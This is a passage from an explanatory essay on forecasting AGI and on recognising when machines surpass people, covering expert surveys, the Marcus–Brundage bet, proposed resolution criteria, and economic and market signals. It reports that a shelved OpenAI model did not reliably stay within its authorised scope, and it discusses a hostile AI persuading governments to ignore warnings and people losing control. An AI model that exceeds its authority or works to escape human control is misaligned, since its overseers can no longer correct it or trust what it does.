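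Experts can also mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, discusses the 69-year gap from 2023 but gives the wrong definition of high-level machine intelligence, requiring only that a machine "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the survey from the early 2010s, defined the term that way. A machine that couldn't write fiction might meet this older standard but would fail AI Impacts' version, which covers every task.

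AI Impacts also told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, which excludes any delay between AI being able to outcompete people and actually doing so. It told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as courts accepting only people as jurors. This affects forecasts about art, because some readers want a novel partly because a person wrote it. Respondents who followed the instruction would have ignored that preference, so their dates are for when AI's work is as good as people's, whether or not it comes from anyone's experience.

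### Forecasts with narrower requirements

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) about a form of AGI that leaves out physical work. The system must be on sale and cost at most five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

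The "if" makes the median date several years earlier. A 50% chance of arriving by 2050, given an 80% chance of arriving at all, is a 40% chance overall. Experts put the 75% point at 2065, again assuming that it happens, which is a 60% chance overall. A straight line between those two overall chances reaches 50% in about 2057. This is a rough estimate, because the median chance and the median dates may come from different people.

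Even 2050 is later than the 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence. Yet the panel's AGI should arrive first or at the same time, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would also do every office job better. The differences in scope therefore can't explain the later date. Some of the gap could come from waiting for companies to sell the system and for the panel to agree about it. The rest is probably because different people answered questions in a different format.

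The allowance on cost may not matter for long. If the price of AI work halved every year, a system that cost five times as much as a person would match human wages in a little over two years. But when it first arrived, it would be too expensive to win most contests with people, so a system could meet the panel's definition of AGI without meeting a success definition.

It is less clear whether the system has to be a good novelist. Writing fiction is a non-physical occupation, so the system would have to do 90% of a novelist's tasks better than nearly all professional novelists. If someone counted ten tasks, including research, proofreading and answering letters from readers, a system could pass by doing all of them that well except writing the novel. A footnote in the same post instead describes AGI as outperforming the best people on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would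 make it easy to leave out novelists altogether.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two AGI questions. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To count as weakly general, one system has to pass for a person in a typed conversation, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old Atari game quickly. The tests for the first general system include a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine, and assembling a model car with a robot. About 1,800 people answered the first question and 1,900 the second, on the same site, so most of the four-year gap probably comes from the harder tests. Neither set of tests requires a machine to sell anything or write a good story.

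The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This comes closer to a success definition. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. They assume companies will go as fast as the technology allows, so any pauses would make the real date later.

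Kokotajlo and Lifland agree on the definition of an automated coder but disagree a lot about when it will arrive. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that it will arrive by April 2030, but Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070.

One of their methods shows that raising the standard for a fast-growing ability barely delays the forecast date. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers at the leading companies work twice as fast. Subtracting 1 from that figure gives the gain from using AI, which he thinks doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when engineers work 20 times as fast, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the date in May 2028. If the requirement were 32 times, the date would be only three or four months later. Adding a slow-growing ability to the list, however, could delay it by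 decades.

Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, defines a similar milestone called "parity". The leading AI company reaches parity once it would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing its entire technical staff. The author previously used a different threshold, at which firing the staff would slow the company down by 25% or less, but expects both to be reached at about the same time.

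Loosely worded questions tend to get earlier dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that matches or beats a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks it wasn't trained for. 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, defined as far better than the best experts in many fields. Doing "a wide range" of tasks is much easier than doing "every" task, though such a small survey may also have attracted people with unusual views.

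We can compare the main forecasts by whether the AI needs to be good at art and whether it needs to be cheap enough to compete.

| Forecast | 50% date | Good at art? | Cheap enough to compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | 2027 to 2030 | No | Yes, at coding |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | 2028 | No | No |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | 2032 | No | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | Yes | Yes |
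| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2050, if before 2100 | Probably, for fiction | Not necessarily |
| Full automation of labour | 2098 | Yes | Yes |

The forecasts that include art have later dates, but this doesn't show that people expect art to cause the delay. Those forecasts also include much other work, such as surgery and house wiring in AI Impacts' case, and respondents may have expected any of it to come last.

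### Novels and songs as milestones

AI Impacts also asks about individual abilities, including several artistic ones. It has asked when AI could write a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* best-seller list, when it could produce a song good enough for the US Top 40, and when it could produce a new song that listeners couldn't distinguish from the work of a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

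In the 2016 survey, the forecast date for the bestseller was 2049. By 2023 it was slightly before 2030, according to *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024). The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives at least a 50% chance of the imitation song by 2028.

Neither date has arrived, and it may be hard to tell when either prediction comes true. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. An AI-written bestseller would therefore be good evidence of feasibility, but not seeing one would be only weak evidence against it, because perhaps no lab had tried.

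The questions also define artistic ability in different ways. A best-seller list measures sales, and a poor novel might reach one because journalists were curious about its author. Imitating Taylor Swift well enough to fool listeners requires skill, but not an original style.

AI may gain abilities in an order that experts don't expect. Respondents in 2023 put proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, among the most distant tasks, later than writing a bestseller. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that even in 2025, a quarter of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI only about a 30% chance of solving one of the seven by 2040. But in late November 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved one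 of them, the Riemann hypothesis, and in the same issue called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing. Because the capacity date depends on whichever ability comes last, misjudging the order can make a forecast of that date wrong.

Forecasters sometimes combine art with other abilities, which makes the result hard to interpret. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every software engineer and develops cures for cancer. It initially reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. In *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected this to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to pick "rapid" as the best description of what had happened. A panelist might pick "rapid" even if AI had developed the cures but hadn't written the novels, so we can't use the figure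 to predict when AI will write good novels.

In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence made more specific predictions about what AI could do by the end of the year, and it checked them in August. For two kinds of creative work, it gave AI an 80% chance of doing an easier task and a 20% chance of doing a harder one.

| Task, from one paragraph of instructions | Chance given | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
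| A four-minute film with two characters and a fairly coherent plot | 80% | Close, but no convincing example |
| A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
| A two-hour visual novel as good as the trashiest ones people buy | 80% | Probably achieved |
| A ten-hour text adventure, or a visual novel, as good as or better than named favourites | 20% | Not yet |

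These predictions are easier to settle than the question of whether AI is creative, because each one gives a length and something to compare the work with. The author still had to rely partly on personal taste and on advice from two AI models. The post also warns that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so a forecast with a precise criterion may come true before AI has the broader ability people had in mind.

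### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They disagreed about whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, group the tasks by how well people can do them:

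- Ordinary adults can follow a new film and know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- Experts can write persuasive legal briefs without citing imaginary cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- The most accomplished people can write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, and translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. For the books, screenplays and discoveries, the AI may have little or no human help.

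A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The AI can be adapted to a task, but ten completely separate systems don't count.

The pass mark of eight creates a third kind of rule. AI needs any eight abilities on the list, rather than all of them or a particular combination that would beat people in a contest. The date that matters is when AI gains the eighth ability, whichever that is. If AI masters everything except the Pulitzer-calibre books, the screenplays and the discoveries, it scores seven and Marcus wins, so Brundage needs at least one of those three. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at everything else, including the discoveries, for Brundage to win.

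If Brundage loses, he will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Each has also promised to donate his full amount if he wins, to a charity of his own choice. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and both men ask readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

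Other forecasters were much less confident. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. Their forecast predates nearly two years of further progress, so it is a poor guide to his chances now.

The bet is still open. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi. The judges may not accept this as success on the translation task, which will probably require translating 20 out of 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics. They might also decide that the proof doesn't count as a Nobel-calibre discovery made with little or no human help, because Alpöge contributed and there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

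Video games are another uncertain case. Planned Obsolescence reports that one of Anthropic's models finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but that AI agents were still well below top players at *Slay the Spire* in August. The bet requires the AI to learn only the basics of a game, but it must do so quickly and for almost any game.

Writing remains AI's clearest weakness. Readers have preferred short AI passages to human ones in some experiments, but this doesn't show that AI can write a Pulitzer-calibre book. Brundage could still win without either writing task if the judges accepted the mathematics as a great discovery. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so by their standard an AI could be general even if it couldn't write a great novel or screenplay.

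### Two questions that judges could settle

A resolution criterion is the observable condition that settles a forecast as right or wrong. Someone who wants to forecast when AI will meet a success definition could use this one:

> The answer is yes if AI-run companies beat human-run companies in a trial that ends by 31 December 2035. The organisers draw ten industries at random from an official list. In each, 50 companies run by AI and 50 run by people start with the same capital and trade for two years. All pay market prices for labour and computing, and none may accept outside money. People may sign documents for the AI-run companies but may not choose their products, prices, suppliers or staff. The human-run companies may use any software that was on sale in January 2025. The AI-run companies win an industry if they finish with more money in total than the human-run companies, and they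 must win at least eight of the ten industries. If nobody holds the trial, the question is void.

Equal capital prevents the AI side from winning just by having more money, and using 50 companies on each side reduces the effect of one lucky success. Fixing the date of the software keeps the human standard from rising as AI improves. Voiding the question if there is no trial means forecasters don't have to guess whether anyone will fund one.

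The trial tests whether machines can win customers and money in business. It doesn't cover war or politics, where nobody should run such a contest. To forecast actual displacement, we could ask when AI-run companies will make more than half of all sales in the same industries, counting a company as AI-run if AI has chosen its products, prices and staff for a full year. Economic growth wouldn't answer that question, because an economy can grow whether AI or people are winning.

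For a capacity definition, the list of abilities has to come first, and each ability needs its own test. This version uses the four from the invented example, with fiction standing in for art:

> The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2035, one AI system surpasses leading human experts in each of four separate blind tests, covering persuasion, strategy, research and fiction. For fiction, the system writes 20 novels of at least 60,000 words, choosing the subjects itself. Twenty novelists who have been finalists for a major literary prize since 2015 each write one on the same terms. A hundred regular readers and 20 critics judge the books without knowing who wrote them. Several people from each group read every book. The system passes this test if both groups give its novels a higher average score, if at least one of its novels is among the five best overall, and if readers find its novels as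 different from one another as the novelists' are. If nobody holds the tests, the question is void.

The criterion requires a top-five novel because a system could get a high average by writing 20 competent books and no outstanding one. The variety requirement would rule out a system that wrote nearly the same novel 20 times. Anyone using this criterion would also have to describe the other three tests in as much detail before anyone made a forecast.

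The imaginary machine would probably pass the business trial but certainly fail the fiction test. Someone who thinks art has to come from the artist's own life would need a different criterion, based on what happened to the system before it wrote the books.

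## Recognising that machines have surpassed people

If nobody holds the trial or the blind tests, anyone who has to say whether machines have surpassed people will need other evidence, such as growth figures, interest rates and test scores. These change at different times. A historian can use evidence that comes late, but a regulator who wants to keep people in control needs an early signal.

Anyone trying to recognise this change also needs to decide which event to look for. Under a definition based on success, it could be machines becoming able to outcompete people, people losing the ability to stop them, or machines holding most of the world's resources, and these could happen years apart. Under a definition based on capacity, it is the moment when a machine gains the last ability on the list of required abilities. If that ability is writing novels, economic growth and interest rates might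 not change at all.

### Economic growth

Researchers often define powerful AI by its effect on the economy. Ajeya Cotra, for example, describes transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that faster growth may come too late to be a useful signal. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and thinks it will probably come before growth speeds up.

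Faster economic growth and loss of control may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. To speed up the world economy, companies would have to design new products, test them, build factories and break into markets that older firms dominate. The AI would also have to cost less than the workers it replaced. But a political faction that wanted power could find it worth paying $1 million a day to run a single system. Conquest can also be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments to ignore the people warning about it.

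Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't start growing very fast until about 1850. Someone watching only world output would have noticed the change long after Europe's dominance had become hard to reverse.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* gives the best reply, which is that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Population is only a rough substitute for output, but these figures suggest that someone watching the leading countries would have had an earlier warning. Kokotajlo agreed that it is better to watch the leading countries than the whole world,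 and said the example supported him less than he had thought. He still thinks an observer before 1700 could have dismissed the faster growth as recovery from earlier disasters.

The reply weakens his example but not his argument about timing. He attributes a stronger challenge to that argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects companies to bring AI products to market much faster than earlier inventions. If so, growth could rise in the months or years before anyone builds a system capable of taking control. On the other side, Matthew Barnett, another commenter, notes that inventions such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo could reduce output at first, because firms had to pay to reorganise around them.

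Economic growth is more useful as a sign that machines are gaining resources. In the earlier example, machines start with 1% of everything and their holdings grow by 20% a year, while human-run holdings grow by 3%. If output grows in line with holdings, total growth is 3% + 17% × the machines' share. Kokotajlo suggests 9% a year as noticeably fast growth. The economy would reach that rate in year 26, when machines held about 35% of the total, four years before they held half.

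### Interest rates and share prices

Investors care about the future, so their behaviour could change before the economy does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected powerful AI soon, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more interest to attract savings. A simplified formula, which ignores uncertainty, is:

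*r* = *δ* + *γg* + *p*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *δ* is how impatient people are, and *g* is how fast they expect their consumption to grow. The number *γ* describes how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and *p* is the yearly chance of an event that would make savings worthless, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance.

Suppose *δ* is 1% and *γ* is 1. If people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. It is 11% if they expect 10% growth and no risk of extinction, or 2% growth and an 8% yearly chance of extinction. A high rate could therefore be a sign that something enormous was coming, but we couldn't tell from the rate alone whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

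Chow and colleagues published their argument in January 2023, when real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of this rise to technology companies' spending on computing. But by his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about a point to real rates, so if investors expected 10% growth, rates would be near 10%, far higher than they are.

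In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked for faster reactions by tracking yields on US government bonds (the yearly return investors get for holding them) before and after 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. These falls were larger than Andrews and Farboodi would expect by chance.

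Halperin told Fortune that this "would suggest that the market on average has been disappointed". But yields fell mainly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner, which disappointment doesn't easily explain. Yields might also fall if the gains went mainly to wealthy people who save a lot, or if investors became less worried about extinction. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether investors have lowered their growth expectations. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Kung and colleagues propose that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances, which makes its bonds safer.

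Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Their results suggest that investors take AI seriously, but not that investors expect machines to surpass people by any particular date.

Low interest rates are also weak evidence that powerful AI is not about to arrive. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors can't get rich by betting that it will arrive soon. By the time the bet paid off, they would be dead or so rich that the winnings hardly mattered. They would do better to spend more now, but one person's spending is too small to move interest rates.

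Another possible signal is the share prices of AI companies, which Kokotajlo thinks would be better to watch than world output, though still not very good. Halperin dislikes share prices because they reflect too many things at once. Even AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall, because competition between AI companies might keep profits low however capable their products became, and higher interest rates would reduce the present value of future profits.

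### Counting who controls what

The most direct evidence would be the machines' share of resources. If "surpassed" means that machines hold most resources, their share passes half at the moment they surpass people. If it means that machines can win or that people can't stop them, their share may not reach half until long afterwards.

No single organisation could measure how much AI controls today. Statistics offices collect companies' sales, land registries record who owns property, and grid operators know how much electricity large customers use. But their records list only the legal owners, who are people, companies and governments. To find out who was in control, statistics offices would have to ask companies who chose their products, prices, suppliers and staff over the past year, and how often people overruled the AI. Inspectors would need to check some of the answers, since a company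 might exaggerate its use of AI to impress investors or hide it to avoid regulation. Every country would have to ask the same questions, and an international body such as the United Nations would have to combine the results.

Companies where AI proposes and a manager approves would be the hardest to classify. Suppose they make 38% of a country's sales, companies where AI decides alone make 12%, and companies where people decide make the other 50%. The machines' share is 12% if the managers consider each proposal, but 50% if they approve everything without reading it. An inspector could check how long managers spend on each decision and how often they reject a proposal. Running a company for a week without AI would show whether its managers could take over again.

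The results would also be out of date by publication. In the earlier example, the machines' share rises by about 3.8 percentage points a year when it is near half, so figures 18 months old would be nearly six points too low.

### False alarms and misses

A brief run of luck, or investors covering an AI's losses, can cause a false alarm, which is a claim that machines have surpassed people when they haven't. Frequent checks make false alarms from luck more likely. Suppose a regulator checks every month whether AI-run companies have outsold human-run ones, and luck alone produces a positive result 2% of the time. If luck in one month doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%. Waiting for two positive results in a row reduces the chance to about 2%.

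Waiting doesn't rule out a subsidy, because an investor can cover losses every month for years. The regulator would have to look at the companies' costs and ask who was paying them.

A miss is the opposite error, in which machines have surpassed people but nobody has recognised it. This can happen when a company keeps its best system off the market. In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly. In internal tests, according to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Anyone judging AI by its sales would have no figures for this model. The report doesn't show that the model has surpassed people, since a system can exceed its authority without being exceptionally capable. But if it had, outsiders would need access to OpenAI's test results to find out.

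Test conditions can also hide an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that ARC Prize uses to test AI. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running the model with software that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised older material. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes ARC Prize's explanation that it tests every model without its maker's special settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good way to compare models, but someone trying not to overlook an ability should also know what each model can do with its best settings.

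How much evidence to require depends on which error would be worse. If *p* is the chance that machines have surpassed people, raising the alarm is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for acting is 1/21, or about 5%. A regulator deciding whether to inspect a data centre might reasonably act on such a small chance, but a newspaper editor should want much stronger evidence before printing that machines have surpassed people.

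### Intelligence that looks like noise

Machine intelligence might get harder to recognise as machines improve. Hutter warns that people outside a society of very advanced software minds might eventually be unable to recognise its activity as intelligent. At first, outsiders could record the minds' activity and study it in slow motion. But if the minds worked 1,000 times as fast as people, replaying one day of their activity at human speed would take nearly three years. The outsiders would fall further behind until they could measure only rough physical quantities such as heat.

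Hutter's other reason is compression. A computer compresses a message by describing its patterns more briefly, for example by replacing a thousand repetitions of "AB" with an instruction to print "AB" a thousand times. Once it has removed every pattern, what remains looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the method. Advanced minds would have good reason to compress their information to save memory. An outside observer might therefore see something like an interesting physical process, with no sign of thought.

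Recognising that machines have surpassed people would be harder under a capacity definition than under a success definition. People could notice that they had lost their land and electricity to machines without understanding the machines' minds, but they might be unable to judge the machines' creativity. Hutter expects a virtual society to have its own art and fashions, and people might dismiss the art as noise even if its intended audience loved it.

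### Dropping a test once machines pass it

When a machine passes a test of intelligence, people often decide that the test didn't measure intelligence after all. Chess is the usual example. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people concluded that playing chess well took less general intelligence than they had thought. They had good reason to, because Deep Blue played superb chess but couldn't do anything else.

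But people sometimes reject a test only because a machine has passed it. Someone who always does this could never recognise that machines had surpassed people. One safeguard is to write down in advance what a pass would show. Researchers can still replace a test if they find a fault in it, but they should say what the fault is and keep reporting the old result.

People can also lower the standard. A company might pick the test its new model did best on, then advertise the model as superhuman. Writing down the criterion in advance would help here too.

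### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6*, reports that OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. In March Huang had accepted building a billion-dollar company as the standard for AGI, but Roytburg notes that he didn't mention that standard this time. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had also recently called the term effectively meaningless.

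OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared Jensen Huang's post and said the "AGI era" was beginning, whether people thought AGI was this model, the last one or the next one. The day Huang posted, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition and had a financial interest in the claim. That interest doesn't make the claim false, but nobody can check the claim without a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* reports that Marcus then offered his own ten-point standard and said Astra met only one or two of the points.

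*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. It says he helped develop a definition of AGI but now uses the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. Forrester has a point, because very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. However, Marcus didn't invent the tasks in response to Astra, since he and Brundage had agreed on them in December 2024. They also agreed only that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so a system with fewer successes may still have it.

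Halperin told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is weak evidence about Astra, a newer model.

The strongest evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between moves. Astra completed 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person ARC Prize tested. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

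Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol used the standard software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a huge improvement. It also reports that ARC Prize was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, an ARC Prize co-founder, said there wasn't yet enough evidence to call it that.

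ARC Prize declined to draw a conclusion about all intellectual work from a set of games, but it didn't withdraw the test or dispute the score after a machine passed. Learning unfamiliar games quickly is good evidence that a system can adapt, but it doesn't show that the system can run a shop or write a good novel.

Whether Huang was right therefore depends on the definition of AGI, which he left out. If AGI means learning these games about as efficiently as the median person, his claim is reasonable. If it means being able to build a billion-dollar company, he gave no evidence that Astra could. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the idea was still hypothetical. Calling Astra superhuman on a success definition would require evidence that it could outcompete people for money or control, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure.

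When the markets reopened two days after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, rose 15%. Luria thought investors were responding to OpenAI regaining the lead over its rivals. That would explain why companies closely tied to OpenAI gained, even if investors didn't believe that AGI had arrived.

### Placing three machines

We can sort machines by whether they outcompete people generally and whether they make art that people value.

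| | People value its art | People don't value its art, or it makes none |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcompetes people generally** | None of the three | The imaginary machine, which wins every contest for money and resources |
| **Doesn't outcompete people generally** | A frontier model of late 2026, which makes popular pictures and prose but has not shown that it can beat people in business | A chess engine, which beats everyone at chess and does nothing else |

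The chess engine is the easiest case to classify. It can't use its skill at chess to win customers or land. It may find beautiful moves, which would count as new ways to solve a problem, but it doesn't make art for an audience.

The frontier model's place in the bottom row is less certain. Astra leads the other models in Andon Labs' vending machine simulation but falls well short of a good human strategy. Luna's shop in San Francisco, which runs on an older model, was losing money. Leading models have beaten expert human persuaders, but persuasion is only one kind of work. A more capable, unreleased system might belong in the top row without our knowing.

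The model is in the left-hand column because people have often preferred AI-generated passages and pictures in blind comparisons, though most of those comparisons used short works by older models. It would move to the right-hand column if we required art to draw on the artist's own life.

We can classify the imaginary machine without evidence because we invented it to win without making anything that people value. A real machine with the same record would be harder to classify. We would have to check that nobody was subsidising it and that people hadn't made its decisions, and we would have to show its novels to readers who didn't know a machine had written them.
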